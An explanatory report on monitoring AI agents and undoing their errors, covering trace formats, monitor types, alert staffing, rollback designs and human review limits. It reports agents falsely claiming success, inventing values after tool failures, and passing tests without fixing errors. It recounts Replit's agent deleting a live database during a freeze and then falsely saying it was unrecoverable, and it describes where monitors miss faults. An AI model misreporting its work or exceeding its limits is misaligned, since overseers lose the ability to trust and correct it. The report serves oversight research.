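OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, is developing one for AI agents. A trace in this format consists of spans. Each span records one operation, when it started and ended, and which larger operation it belongs to. For the refund, one span would cover the agent's whole run and contain a span for each call to the model and one for each tool the agent used. Since every product is supposed to use the same labels, such as "execute_tool", one monitoring program could read traces from several vendors' agents.

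A trace can follow the format and still lack what a reviewer needs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires traces to record the type of operation and, if it failed, the type of error. But recording the instructions and messages sent to the model is "opt-in", presumably because they contain private data and take up space. By default, the shop could see that the agent called the refund tool but not what the manager or customer had asked for.

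The format is also unfinished. In June 2026 the project moved its AI conventions into a separate repository, which had no official release by 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). Labels have also changed between versions. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for monitoring data, reports that one change replaced the label for the model's provider, so a monitor searching for the old label would find nothing in newer traces.

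Agent products differ in how they supply traces. According to AAIF, a foundation for open-source agent software, OpenHands has tracing built in, Goose can export traces, OpenClaw exports them through a plugin, and Hermes mainly keeps transcripts.

### Errors that raise no alarm

Much ordinary software monitoring relies on failed requests and error messages, but an agent can make a serious mistake without producing either. When a wrong refund goes through, the payment company returns the same success code as for a correct one. The cause of a failure can also lie many steps earlier in the trace. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an outdated memory record at step 3 and fails at step 18 as a result. OpenTelemetry's spans don't record how old such a memory is.

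Agents also report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated personal apps and a program checks the resulting database. Agents designed to announce when they had finished falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures.

Some false reports begin when a tool fails. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that after a failure, agents invented a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. If the carrier's system returned an empty reply that looked like a success, the refund agent might tell the customer that her parcel was lost. Adding one sentence to the instructions, with a named way to report a failure, reduced these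 inventions about tenfold. The company that runs the tool and the company that writes the agent's instructions could therefore each prevent some errors that are hard to detect later.

Testing before release doesn't find all of agents' errors. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) identified 170 silent failures in 1,030 traces (17%) from seven agent frameworks, in which tests passed but security requirements weren't met. The tasks came from security-focused datasets, so this rate may not apply to other work.

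### How monitors detect errors

People seldom watch agents work in real time. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely did, probably because they gave agents small, quick tasks and could check the final output instead. Monitoring at scale therefore depends on software, and each main method misses different errors.

Fixed rules are the simplest checks. A rule can block a refund for a parcel that the carrier lists as delivered, or check an agent's report after the work is done. Dubey tested a program that recalculated an agent's stated total from the tool results the agent had received. It caught 60% of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised the share of failures caught to 96%.

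A rule like this works only if the task has a checkable answer and the data used to check it is reliable. If the carrier wrongly lists a delivered parcel as lost, the rule will allow the refund. If a tool returns a wrong but plausible price, the recalculated total will match the agent's incorrect one.

Another kind of monitor learns what normal runs look like and raises an alert when a new run's sequence of steps differs too much. Across Dubey's datasets, this method caught between 48% and 100% of cases in which an agent got stuck repeating the same call, but at most 20% of cases in which the agent received the wrong document. An agent that reads the wrong customer's order might still follow the usual sequence of looking up the order, looking up the parcel and issuing a refund.

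This kind of monitor also depends on the model it was set up for. When Dubey adjusted a monitor to an agent running on one model and then used it on an agent running on another, it flagged 75% of healthy runs. Readjusting it restored its performance. A new version of the same model might disrupt the monitor less, but a firm would still want to know when its provider changes the model.

The third method uses a second model, often called a judge, to assess the agent's actions. A judge can interpret instructions, so it can detect when an agent asked to find a parcel starts redesigning the shop's returns policy. Dubey's judge caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy runs. It caught every case in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those involving corrupted information. The monitor for unusual sequences caught all the corrupted-information cases in the same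 dataset, so using both should catch more than either alone.

The same text that fools people can fool automated judges. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that judges treated a confident final message as evidence that the task was complete.

Dubey's results are useful for comparing methods but less useful for estimating how often each would work in a business. The study is a single-author preprint that mostly used small models, and Dubey deliberately introduced many of the faults. The monitor for unusual sequences caught only one of three fabrications that arose naturally.

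A check on business outcomes is based on the result of the agent's work rather than the agent's own account of it. If the shop's nightly comparison of refunds with the carrier's list also covered replacement parcels, it would catch the refund that the gateway allowed. The comparison would still miss an email that wrongly told a customer she was owed nothing, and it may run too late to stop a payment.

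A computer-aided design experiment in *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) suggests how much checking the result can help. Agents that produced a design in one attempt claimed success on 153 of 156 tries. In 22 cases the design looked valid but failed at least one requirement. When the agents had to measure the design before claiming success, that number fell to five. The experiment used only 13 tasks, all with requirements that a program could measure.

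Many business tasks have no such measurement. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that an agent may give several acceptable answers to the same request. It also observes that developers who find an error in a trace rarely turn it into an automatic test, so the same error can pass unnoticed next time.

### False alerts and staffing

Suppose a firm's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 0.1% are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

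| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only about one alert in twelve is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alert, the day's alerts take 91 hours. If each reviewer spends six hours per shift checking, the firm needs 15 reviewers every day, or about 21 employees if each works five days a week.

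A detector that caught 99% of the harmful actions would add only nine alerts. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would cut the total to 190 alerts, which three reviewers could handle.

The safer the agent, the less likely each alert is to be correct. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, the original detector would produce nine true alerts and 1,000 false ones. Reviewers who see 111 false alarms for every real one will probably start dismissing alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen compare this to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important ones.

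The firm could have a second model recheck the alerts. If that model performed as well as Dubey's judge, and its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, it would pass on about 49 true alerts and 52 false ones. Two reviewers could check these alerts, but the firm would then miss 51 harmful actions a day instead of 10.

Fixed rules look better, though a test with no false alarms can be misleading. Dubey's recalculation check wrongly flagged none of 63 healthy runs in one batch and none of 64 in another, but a check that wrongly flags about 2% of healthy runs could produce the same result. That would be twice the false alarm rate assumed here.

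### Where to monitor, and what it costs

Monitoring fewer actions can reduce false alerts. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, whose authors include employees of OpenAI and Microsoft, defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that flags unusual behaviour as it happens and either stops the agent or alerts a person. It recommends stronger monitoring when the stakes are high, an action is hard to reverse, or the agent's design gives it more freedom, for example to choose its own tools. Like IMDA, it treats payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible.

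In the example above, suppose that all 100 harmful actions were among 5,000 payments and deletions. Monitoring only those 5,000 would still produce 90 true alerts, but only 49 false ones. In practice, some harmful actions would be of other kinds, such as sending an email, and the firm would miss them.

Srikumar and Nguyen respond to the objection that firms should restrict agents rather than monitor them. They agree that restrictions matter but argue that restrictions only work against failures someone has predicted. This is a good reason to have some monitoring, though Dubey's results suggest that monitors also do best on the kinds of failure their designers expected.

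Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. Dubey reports that a second model that judges every step can cost more than the agent itself, while the monitor for unusual sequences takes less than a thousandth of a second per step. Screening in two stages can also reduce the cost. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computing needed for its classifiers, which look for policy violations in a model's output, from 23% to about 1%. Anthropic ran a light check on everything and used a check that needs more computing only on what the first one flagged.

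Storing the records is expensive too. Splunk, a monitoring company owned by Cisco, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering staff in ten countries. In 57% of organisations, monitoring data cost more than the infrastructure it covered, according to IT-Online's *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (2026). This figure is for monitoring in general, so it doesn't show how much agents add to the cost.

### The data exposure at Meta

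In March 2026 a Meta employee asked an engineering question on an internal forum. An AI agent posted an answer, reportedly without approval (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1471*). The employee followed its advice, which exposed a large amount of company and user data to Meta engineers for two hours. Meta told The Guardian (2026) that "no user data was mishandled" and that a person could also have given bad advice.

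A person made the change that exposed the data, although short accounts of the incident, including Srikumar and Nguyen's, say that the agent exposed it. This affects which monitors could have caught the error. The agent's trace would have contained a forum post but no change to anyone's access, so a rule against agents changing permissions would not have applied. A judge would have needed to know enough about Meta's systems to recognise the advice in the post as wrong. An approval gate on the agent's posts might have helped if the reviewer had that knowledge. An alert on the data itself, triggered when many more employees gained access, would have worked whether the idea for the change came from an agent or a person.

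The exposure lasted two hours even though Meta ran the agent, the forum and the data systems, and so did not need another company's permission to compare the records.

### Oversight suppliers

An adopting firm can also pay an oversight supplier to monitor its agents. Honeycomb sells a tool that groups an agent's spans into conversations and shows them on a timeline. Patronus AI sells Percival, an agent that reads other agents' traces and looks for more than 20 kinds of failure, according to VentureBeat.

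A third-party monitoring supplier can cover agents from several vendors and has less reason than those vendors to overlook the agents' faults. It may also learn from many customers. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, for example, draws on traces from firms that use a variety of models.

But the supplier can analyse only what it receives. In its documentation, Honeycomb tells customers to include a conversation identifier, the agent's name and the type of operation. An outside monitor can produce only a partial analysis if the agent product does not expose its intermediate steps, a limit that *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) acknowledges in its own method.

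*AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) describes most monitoring tools as retrospective, because they collect data for later inspection and do not intervene while the agent works. To stop a wrong refund, the shop would have to connect the supplier's alerts to a system that can hold the payment.

The AI vendor also doesn't know the adopting firm's business. Real Story Group's *From Agentic Pilot to Production, Part 4* says that most agent frameworks log activity, but firms need to explain decisions, for example to show that an agent respected customers' consent. It says that in most cases firms have to build that capability themselves.

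### What shared records would change

The evidence on detection supports dividing the work between the vendor and the adopting firm, with the firm in charge of the final check on results. The firm usually has the best record of what should have happened, and several of the errors described here look normal without that record. A vendor that took over all the monitoring would lack it. But the firm can't see a model's internal state or create a trace that the agent product doesn't supply.

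A common identifier may be the most useful thing to share. If the agent product attached the same number to its trace and to the refund request, and the payment company kept that number, the shop could match each refund to the conversation that led to it. The shop could then check the refund against its own record of replacements before the payment company's hold expired. This check should also reduce false alerts, because a refund that looks odd to the payment company may have an obvious explanation in the shop's records.

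Model providers could share more as well. *Agent System Operations* (2026) suggests using measures of how uncertain a model was about its output. Dubey's results suggest these may add little, since removing them from four datasets did not change the main monitor's performance. Complete tool results and notice before a model changes seem more worth asking for first.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes a shared database of agent failures, similar to the system US aviation staff use to report safety problems. A small firm could then learn about an error before its own agent made it.

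Sharing full traces would expose customers' messages and details about staff. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that more logging can look like accountability even when nobody has gained the authority to intervene. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* reports that 38% of respondents to Splunk's survey said their organisation had not clearly defined who was responsible for monitoring AI. Another company's records would not help those firms much until they named someone to receive the alerts and let that person stop the agent.

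## Which actions can be undone, and by whom

Revoking an agent's credential prevents its next error but doesn't reverse a wrong refund or restore a deleted file. The company that noticed the error often can't repair the damage by itself.

### Erase, offset, or neither

A firm can erase some errors. It can only offset others with a compensating action, such as a new charge after a wrong refund. A few errors can't be erased or offset.

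| Kind of error | Examples | What is left after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Erasable | An edit to a code file; a wrong order status that nobody has used yet | Nothing |
| Offset only | A refund to the wrong customer; an unneeded replacement parcel | A second transaction, and usually some cost or annoyance |
| Neither | An email that gives a customer's address to a stranger; the deletion of the only copy of some data | The original harm |

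*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for erasing a change exactly: someone recorded the full earlier state, whoever makes the repair already has permission to restore it, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the changed state. If an agent marks an order as "lost" and a staff member corrects it a minute later, all three conditions probably hold. If the shop's software has already emailed the customer, the third condition fails, and the shop has to send a second email.

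The same action can therefore be reversible in one setting but not in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs that held unsaved text. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain box, but Safari did not, and none of the three restored text in a richer editor.

They also labelled 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they rated 115 as irreversible. These labels are rough judgements they drafted with AI help. Sufi later reviewed a sample of 150 tools, also with AI help, and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of these matched the draft, and most of the others were stricter.

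### Versions, snapshots and checkpoints

Programmers can already undo errors in code with a version control system such as Git, which saves each set of changes as a commit, a record of what changed and when. If an agent's commit is wrong, the firm can reverse it with a new commit and keep everything added since. Most firms that write software run such a system themselves, so they can do this without an AI vendor's help.

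The choice of command still matters. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a colleague added a commit after the agent's. A standard command to go back one commit dropped the colleague's commit and kept the agent's, though the colleague's file was still on the disk.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, proposed building undo into the software that runs an agent. They argued that if people can reverse an action, they often find it easier to judge its result than to approve it in advance. Their system used Git to undo changes to files. Git tracks only the folder where it was set up, so they confined the agent to that folder.

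For databases, GoEX could use transactions, which are groups of changes that a single command can cancel until someone commits them. GoEX could hold a transaction open while a person reviewed the result, although other users might have to wait. This works only if the tool's builder leaves the transaction open. Waghmare and Sufi tested a database tool that committed each update before reporting back, so a later command to cancel had no effect.

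After the commit, a firm may need a snapshot, a copy of a whole database or disk at one moment, to undo a change. The platform provider usually makes snapshots, and the adopting firm chooses how often. A firm that restores the latest snapshot loses whatever it recorded afterward, and a snapshot is little use if the same command destroys both it and the original. This happened to PocketOS, which at first had to work from a three-month-old copy.

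Agent vendors can supply session checkpoints, which save the state of the agent's own work so that a user can return to it later. These checkpoints mostly don't cover changes the agent makes to outside systems. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from changes to other systems, which it can reverse only in part. *ChronoMem* (2026) saves a copy of an agent's entire long-term memory after every change and restores an old copy when the user asks in ordinary language, but it doesn't try to undo effects in other companies' services. A session checkpoint at PocketOS could have returned the agent to the moment before it sent the delete command, but it would not have restored the deleted volume.

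Restoring only the agent's state can cause a new error. If a shop returns its refund agent to a point before a $60 refund, the agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi mention ACRFence, a design that keeps a separate record of irreversible effects to prevent such repeats. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's context and its working environment, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt. That helps when the environment is a sandbox the vendor controls, but no agent vendor can restore a payment company's ledger.

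### When good changes depend on a bad one

Restoring a snapshot undoes every later change, including the correct ones. Suppose a shop's database shows 50 desk lamps in stock at 9 a.m., when the host takes a snapshot. At 10 a.m. the agent misreads a delivery note and changes the figure to 500. During the day customers buy 60 lamps, and the database correctly subtracts each one. The shop also takes 200 orders for other goods. By evening, when a warehouse worker notices the mistake, the database shows 440 lamps.

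| Repair | Lamps shown | What happens to the day's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the 9 a.m. snapshot | 50 | The database loses all of them, though customers have paid |
| Change the figure back to 50 by hand | 50 | They survive, but the figure ignores the 60 sales |
| Subtract the 450 lamps the agent added | −10 | They survive, and the shop learns that it owes ten lamps |

Subtracting 450 is the right repair. To make it, the shop has to know exactly what the agent changed, which the trace should show, and that the 60 sales were genuine, which only the shop's own records can confirm. The host can restore its snapshot in a minute without knowing either fact, but doing so would cause more damage than the agent did. Even after the right repair, ten customers will have paid for lamps the shop doesn't have, so the shop must refund them or ask them to wait.

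Waghmare and Sufi tested a simple version of this problem in text files. When an agent edited a file and someone else then edited it too, restoring the saved original destroyed the later work in all eight cases. They also tested a three-way merge, which compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version. When the two edits were in separate paragraphs, the merge removed only the agent's edit. When both edits changed the same line, the merge changed nothing and left the decision to a person.

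They also tested a more cautious reversal in a database, which restores an old value only if the agent's value is still there. It left a later correction untouched, as intended. In the lamp example it would change nothing, because 60 sales have altered the figure since. The tests used a few small files and databases with one writer at a time, so they don't show how well either method would work in a busy shop. But they are a good reason to ask any supplier of an undo feature how the feature affects later work.

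### Delayed deletion

A platform provider can make deletion reversible by waiting before it destroys anything. Railway did this for whole projects in March 2025, as Railway's *Changelog #0230* (2025) announced, and later for storage volumes. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes what happens when someone deletes a volume from the dashboard:

1. Railway's server checks that the user is an administrator, and asks for a second proof of identity if the user has set one up.
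2. It marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours ahead but keeps the data.
3. It emails the project's administrators.
4. A background program waits for a cancellation or for the 48 hours to end.
5. If someone cancels, the program removes the mark and restores the volume.
6. If nobody does, another program disconnects the volume and destroys the data on the disk.

If the waiting program fails, it removes the deletion mark and reports the error, so a fault should normally leave the data in place. However, the published code deletes immediately if the caller has not asked for a delay or if the record of who made the change is missing. An agent may trigger an exception like this without knowing that a safer route exists. The agent at PocketOS used an API that had no delay, and Railway (2026) announced the fix on 1 May.

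A delay helps only if

time to notice + time to act < length of the delay.

The time to act includes finding someone who has the power to cancel.

| Case | Time to notice | Time to act | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, if the API had waited and Crane could cancel | Under 10 minutes | Minutes | 48 hours | Data saved |
| PocketOS, if only Railway's staff could cancel | Under 10 minutes | About two days | 48 hours | Too close to call |
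| A little-used database deleted at 6 p.m. on Friday and missed at 9 a.m. on Monday | 63 hours | Minutes | 48 hours | Data lost |
| A wrong refund that a nightly check finds | Up to 24 hours | Minutes | 1 hour | Usually too late |

Crane told Railway's chief executive about the deletion within ten minutes, but the data came back only two days later. A button the customer can press is therefore worth more than another day of delay that depends on a support team. The Friday case shows why the email to administrators matters, though it helps little if nobody at the firm reads email at weekends.

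Customers on Railway's forum have run into both the time limit and gaps in coverage. In *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, a customer whose project held a shop's products and order history could say only that it had been deleted between 7 and 10 May 2026. A Railway employee replied that the project could not be recovered because the 48 hours had passed. Another customer, ebuka101, posted around 24 hours after losing an environment (a separate copy of a project, such as staging or production) and expected a restoration after reading Abdelwahab's article. Railway replied that the article covered projects and volumes but not entire environments, and that the deletion was final.

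These replies also give customers less reason to rely on the off-site "disaster backups" that Abdelwahab says Railway keeps for everyone. He doesn't say how long Railway keeps them or when staff will use them to undo a customer's mistake.

In the same way, an email service can wait before sending a message, and a payment company can wait before paying. *Cordon* (2026) treats changes inside an agent's workspace as reversible, and holds messages and network requests until they pass a check. *Atomix* (2026) releases held actions only once no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. It lets some reversible actions through at once and compensates for them if the task fails. Either design could run at the agent vendor or the adopting firm, so a shop whose payment company offers no delay could still create one in its own gateway, though every customer with a valid refund would have to wait too.

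### Compensating actions and interrupted tasks

When an agent's task involves several companies, no single snapshot covers all of it. The usual solution is the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. Each step has a compensating action, and if a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order.

For example, a shop's agent might exchange a faulty lamp for a more expensive one by creating a replacement order, charging the customer the $15 difference, and booking a courier. If the courier doesn't serve the customer's address, the software refunds the $15 and then cancels the order. If it canceled the order first, the order could already be closed when it tried to issue the refund. The customer may still see a charge and a refund on her statement, because a saga offsets the earlier steps without erasing them.

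*POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, in which a language model writes the compensating actions when it plans the task. GoEX also let a model propose a reverse call if a developer had not supplied one. These reversals can be wrong in subtle ways. Patil and colleagues point out that "delete a message" does not fully reverse "send a message", since the call may also need the number of messages to delete. They accepted that the model could be wrong once for each new kind of action; after that, the system recorded whether the reversal had worked. An adopting firm would do better to write the compensating actions for payments itself, because it knows its contracts and customers.

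Finishing a failed task is sometimes more useful than undoing it. If a ten-step task fails at step nine, restarting it repeats eight steps that already worked. TechRadar's *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures*, an opinion piece by the technology chief of the software company Diagrid, recommends saving progress after each meaningful step so that the task resumes at step nine. Diagrid has an interest in this advice, but the method is well established. Railway's 48-hour wait also uses it, through a program called Temporal that records each step of a process and can resume it after a crash.

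Saved progress may not show whether the step under way when a failure occurred was completed. If the payment company pays a refund but its confirmation gets lost, the agent's software can't tell whether the customer has her money. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this problem by running each task twice, once normally and once with a lost confirmation. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. On tasks they could complete normally, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. When the software simply tried again, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate, such as a second charge.

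The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request. If a request with the same label arrives again, the service returns the earlier result and does nothing more. In the same tests, adding these keys lowered the share of trials with duplicates only to 45.4%, because most of the services ignored them. The three tasks whose services recognised the keys had no duplicates. A private log on the agent's side barely helped (51.7% of trials had duplicates), because the agent couldn't tell from it whether the other company had acted.

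The main tests used two small models and only 12 tasks, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current commercial agents. But the reason for the duplicates doesn't depend on the model. Only the payment company can make its system recognise a repeated request, however good the agent or careful the shop.

### Agents that repair their own errors

The models tested in *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) usually failed to recover fully from errors, which weakens the case an AI vendor might make that a good enough agent will notice and fix its own. Each agent started just after another agent's real mistake, with the mistake still in place. A recovery counted as complete only if the agent corrected the error, damaged nothing else and finished the task. In tasks with a simulated user, it also had to tell the user what had gone wrong. The best of the 12 models recovered fully in 16%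 of runs without help, and in 27% when it received an explanation of the error and guidance on the repair.

These rates include errors that may have had no fix. The researchers found a working repair for 57 of the 129 mistakes, proved that 15 could not be repaired, and could not determine whether the other 57 could be. With guidance, GPT-6.1-sol recovered from 13 of 18 customer service errors that had a known repair. This is much better than the overall figure, but somebody first had to find each error and work out its repair.

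Agents also often passed a task's own test without repairing the original error. In one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 passing runs left the error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested whether agents that operate a computer through its screen could return it to an earlier state. The strongest open model succeeded less than 1% of the time, and the leading commercial models did better but still had limited success.

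Undo works much better when engineers build it in advance. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a group of agents that repair faults in cloud systems. The system refuses any action that has no matching undo, or replaces it with one that does. If an agent tries to delete a file, for example, the system moves the file to a backup volume instead. STRATUS records the state of the cloud system before each attempted repair and logs every change the repair makes. If the cloud system's problems are more serious afterwards, an undo program reverses the changes, starting with the latest. The researchers call this program an agent, but it follows fixed steps and needs no judgement from a model.

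Using GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in one benchmark. It solved two without retries and three when it retried without undoing the failed attempt. Chen and colleagues think retries alone helped little because a failed repair leaves the system in a worse state for the next one. Thirteen problems is a small sample, and the systems were emulations. STRATUS also assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, which rules out the lamp problem, but a shop can't stop its customers from buying things while an agent works.

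Designs that allow rollback are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. Even fewer dealt with outside effects such as payments.

### The Replit case

An agent can also be wrong about whether damage can be repaired. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a company for entrepreneurs, was testing the coding agent of Replit, which also hosts the software its customers build. Lemkin had declared a freeze, which meant the agent was not supposed to change anything. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

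The agent then falsely told him that the database could not be restored. Replit's spokesperson, Patrick Purvis, told IT Brew for its article *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that the agent had made this up, and that Replit's checkpoints could reverse the deletion. Replit has since made the agent search the company's documentation before it answers such questions.

The false answer was dangerous because a customer who believes that data is gone may start rebuilding it by hand and let a recovery period expire. It is safer to ask the company that stores the data. Replit was in a good position to help because it had built the agent and also held the copies, whereas PocketOS had to contact a separate company.

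### Recovery tools from other suppliers

Rubrik, a security and data backup company, released a product in August 2025 that can "rewind" an agent's changes. It takes snapshots of systems the customer has already connected to its monitoring product, including files, databases, configurations and code repositories. A firm with agents from several vendors could use one such tool for all of them, and would have a copy that its cloud host can't delete. Rubrik's head of AI, Devvret Rishi, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a firm's "four walls of control" are harder to undo. The product therefore suits errors in a firm's own records. As with any snapshot, the firm still has to sort out the good changes made after the bad one.

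Firms can build simpler protection themselves. CJ Combs, a consultant at Columbus, set up a holding area for a cleaning company whose agent updates job records. New records wait there, and if a second agent finds signs that one would overwrite a good record, an employee can reverse the change. Avinash Rajeev of the accounting firm PwC suggests leaving critical changes to an ordinary script, which can write an "undo file" with the original values before it changes anything. This costs almost nothing, so a small shop could probably afford it. With an undo file, the shop could have recovered the lamp figure from before the agent's mistake.

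### Who can own recovery

A company can be responsible for recovering from an error only if it holds the earlier state and has the power to restore it, so responsibility depends on the action.

| Agent's action | Best owner of recovery | What the owner needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Editing code or documents | Adopting firm, through version control | Checkpoints from the agent vendor for work not yet committed |
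| Changing business records | Adopting firm | Snapshots from the platform provider and a trace from the agent vendor |
| Deleting storage or a whole project | Platform provider | Prompt notice from the adopting firm |
| Paying, refunding or ordering | Adopting firm, through compensating actions | A way to cancel, and recognition of repeated requests, from the platform provider |
| Stopping halfway through a task | Whoever runs the agent's software | Recognition of repeated requests from the platform provider |
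| Revealing private data to outsiders | Nobody | – |

The model provider is responsible for none of these, because it usually holds neither the records nor the credentials. The agent vendor can be responsible for recovery inside its product and should record what each action changed, but it would need wide access to customers' systems to do more. Some customers might grant that access, but a fault in the vendor's own software would then cause a much larger loss.

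The platform provider matters in most rows, but the adopting firm usually can't tell in advance what a platform will undo. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that services offer an undo call for each action and return the limits on that undo with the action's result. For example, a cloud host might return "reversible for 48 hours, but the fee is not". A service that relies on several others would return the earliest of their undo deadlines. The agent's software could then ask for approval only when the answer was "not reversible", and the firm would know how quickly its checks had to run. Until platforms do this, an adopting firm can at least delete a test database through the same API its agents use and time how long recovery takes.

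No such test will help with an email that reveals a customer's address. The firm has to catch the message before it is sent, usually by holding it for a person or another program to check.

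## Whether human review can keep pace

Agent vendors and adopting firms both tend to name a human approver as the last check. Holding an agent's email until someone has read it, for example, works only if people can read as fast as the agent writes. The Gusto engineer who checks every command on production systems is one person working with an agent on his own tasks. A firm whose agents take hundreds of actions an hour may not be able to check each one.

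### How many reviewers a gate needs

Suppose a large retailer's agents take 1,000 actions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking an hour's actions takes about 8.3 hours of work, so the retailer needs nine people reviewing at once, with almost no time for breaks. Keeping nine reviewers on duty day and night would take about 38 full-time employees.

If the retailer has only one reviewer, a working approval gate slows the agents to that person's pace of 120 actions an hour. If a manager wants the same person to review all 1,000 actions an hour, the reviewer has 3.6 seconds for each, which is enough time to click "approve" but not to look up an order.

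The usual remedy is to review only risky actions. These often take longer to check, because the reviewer has to open the customer's record and work out what happened.

| What people review | Reviews per hour | Time for each | Reviewers needed at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1,000 | 30 seconds | 9 |
| The riskiest 10%, quickly | 100 | 30 seconds | 1 |
| The riskiest 10%, carefully | 100 | 3 minutes | 5 |
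| The riskiest 2%, carefully | 20 | 3 minutes | 1 |

The review load in the last row looks manageable, but it requires a very good rule for picking the actions. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 actions are harmful and the retailer wants a person to see at least nine of them. If the rule can send 100 actions to reviewers, up to 91 of them can be harmless. If it can send only 20, at most 11 can be harmless, so the rule must let through about 99% of the harmless actions while still catching nine of the 10 harmful ones. A simple rule such as "review every refund above $100" is easy to enforce, but it would miss a wrong refund of $60.

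The reviewers then have to recognise the harmful actions. If they see nine and reject 80%, they stop about seven. If they reject only 13.6%, as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did with dangerous commands, they stop about one.

### What people do with approval requests

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change and system command. In Anthropic's earlier data, users approved 93% of these requests, and the newsletter Resilient Cyber took this as an admission that the human check does not work as intended. By August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

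A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Claude Code can also show users a plan before it starts work, and they reject 39% of those plans. Some of these users probably wanted a different design, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. But the difference suggests that people engage more with a description of the whole job than with a request to run one command.

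Anthropic's experiment gives better evidence of fatigue, because each tester saw a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each of the retailer's nine reviewers would reach 50 requests in 25 minutes.

These testers would have added little to the automatic reviewer. It missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only six of those, so having a tester check the commands it approved would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A firm's own engineers might well add more, since their own systems would be at stake.

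Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about system commands.

### How developers review an agent's work

Developers who review an agent's finished work have more context than someone answering a single request, but they take shortcuts too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. Most of them used agents every day.

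The developers oversaw agents by setting limits beforehand, planning the work with them, occasionally watching them run, and reviewing the results. They talked most about the final review, and described two difficulties with it. First, they did not know the code well because they had not written it. One developer who wanted to change a font size spent a long time working out how the agent's code was organised. Second, an agent asked to fix one fault may change other things, so the developer has to review everything again after each fix.

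The developers coped with reviewing agents' code by taking shortcuts. Several read the agent's plan instead of the code, assuming the plan accurately described what the agent had done. Some accepted code because it had passed its tests, although agents' code can pass tests and still be insecure. They skimmed summaries for anything odd. When they didn't know a subject, they tended to trust the agent. One developer released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the lines "looked legit".

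This last shortcut is especially risky because a person who doesn't know the language is the least able to spot a mistake in it.

The sample is small, and the developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so the interviews don't show how common these shortcuts are. But the developers were experienced and worked at well-funded companies, and reviewers elsewhere will often know less about the code and have less time.

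### Code review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured what happened to review across a mid-sized software company, following 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. Within ten months the company had nearly met the target on one measure and exceeded it on others, and it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

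Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

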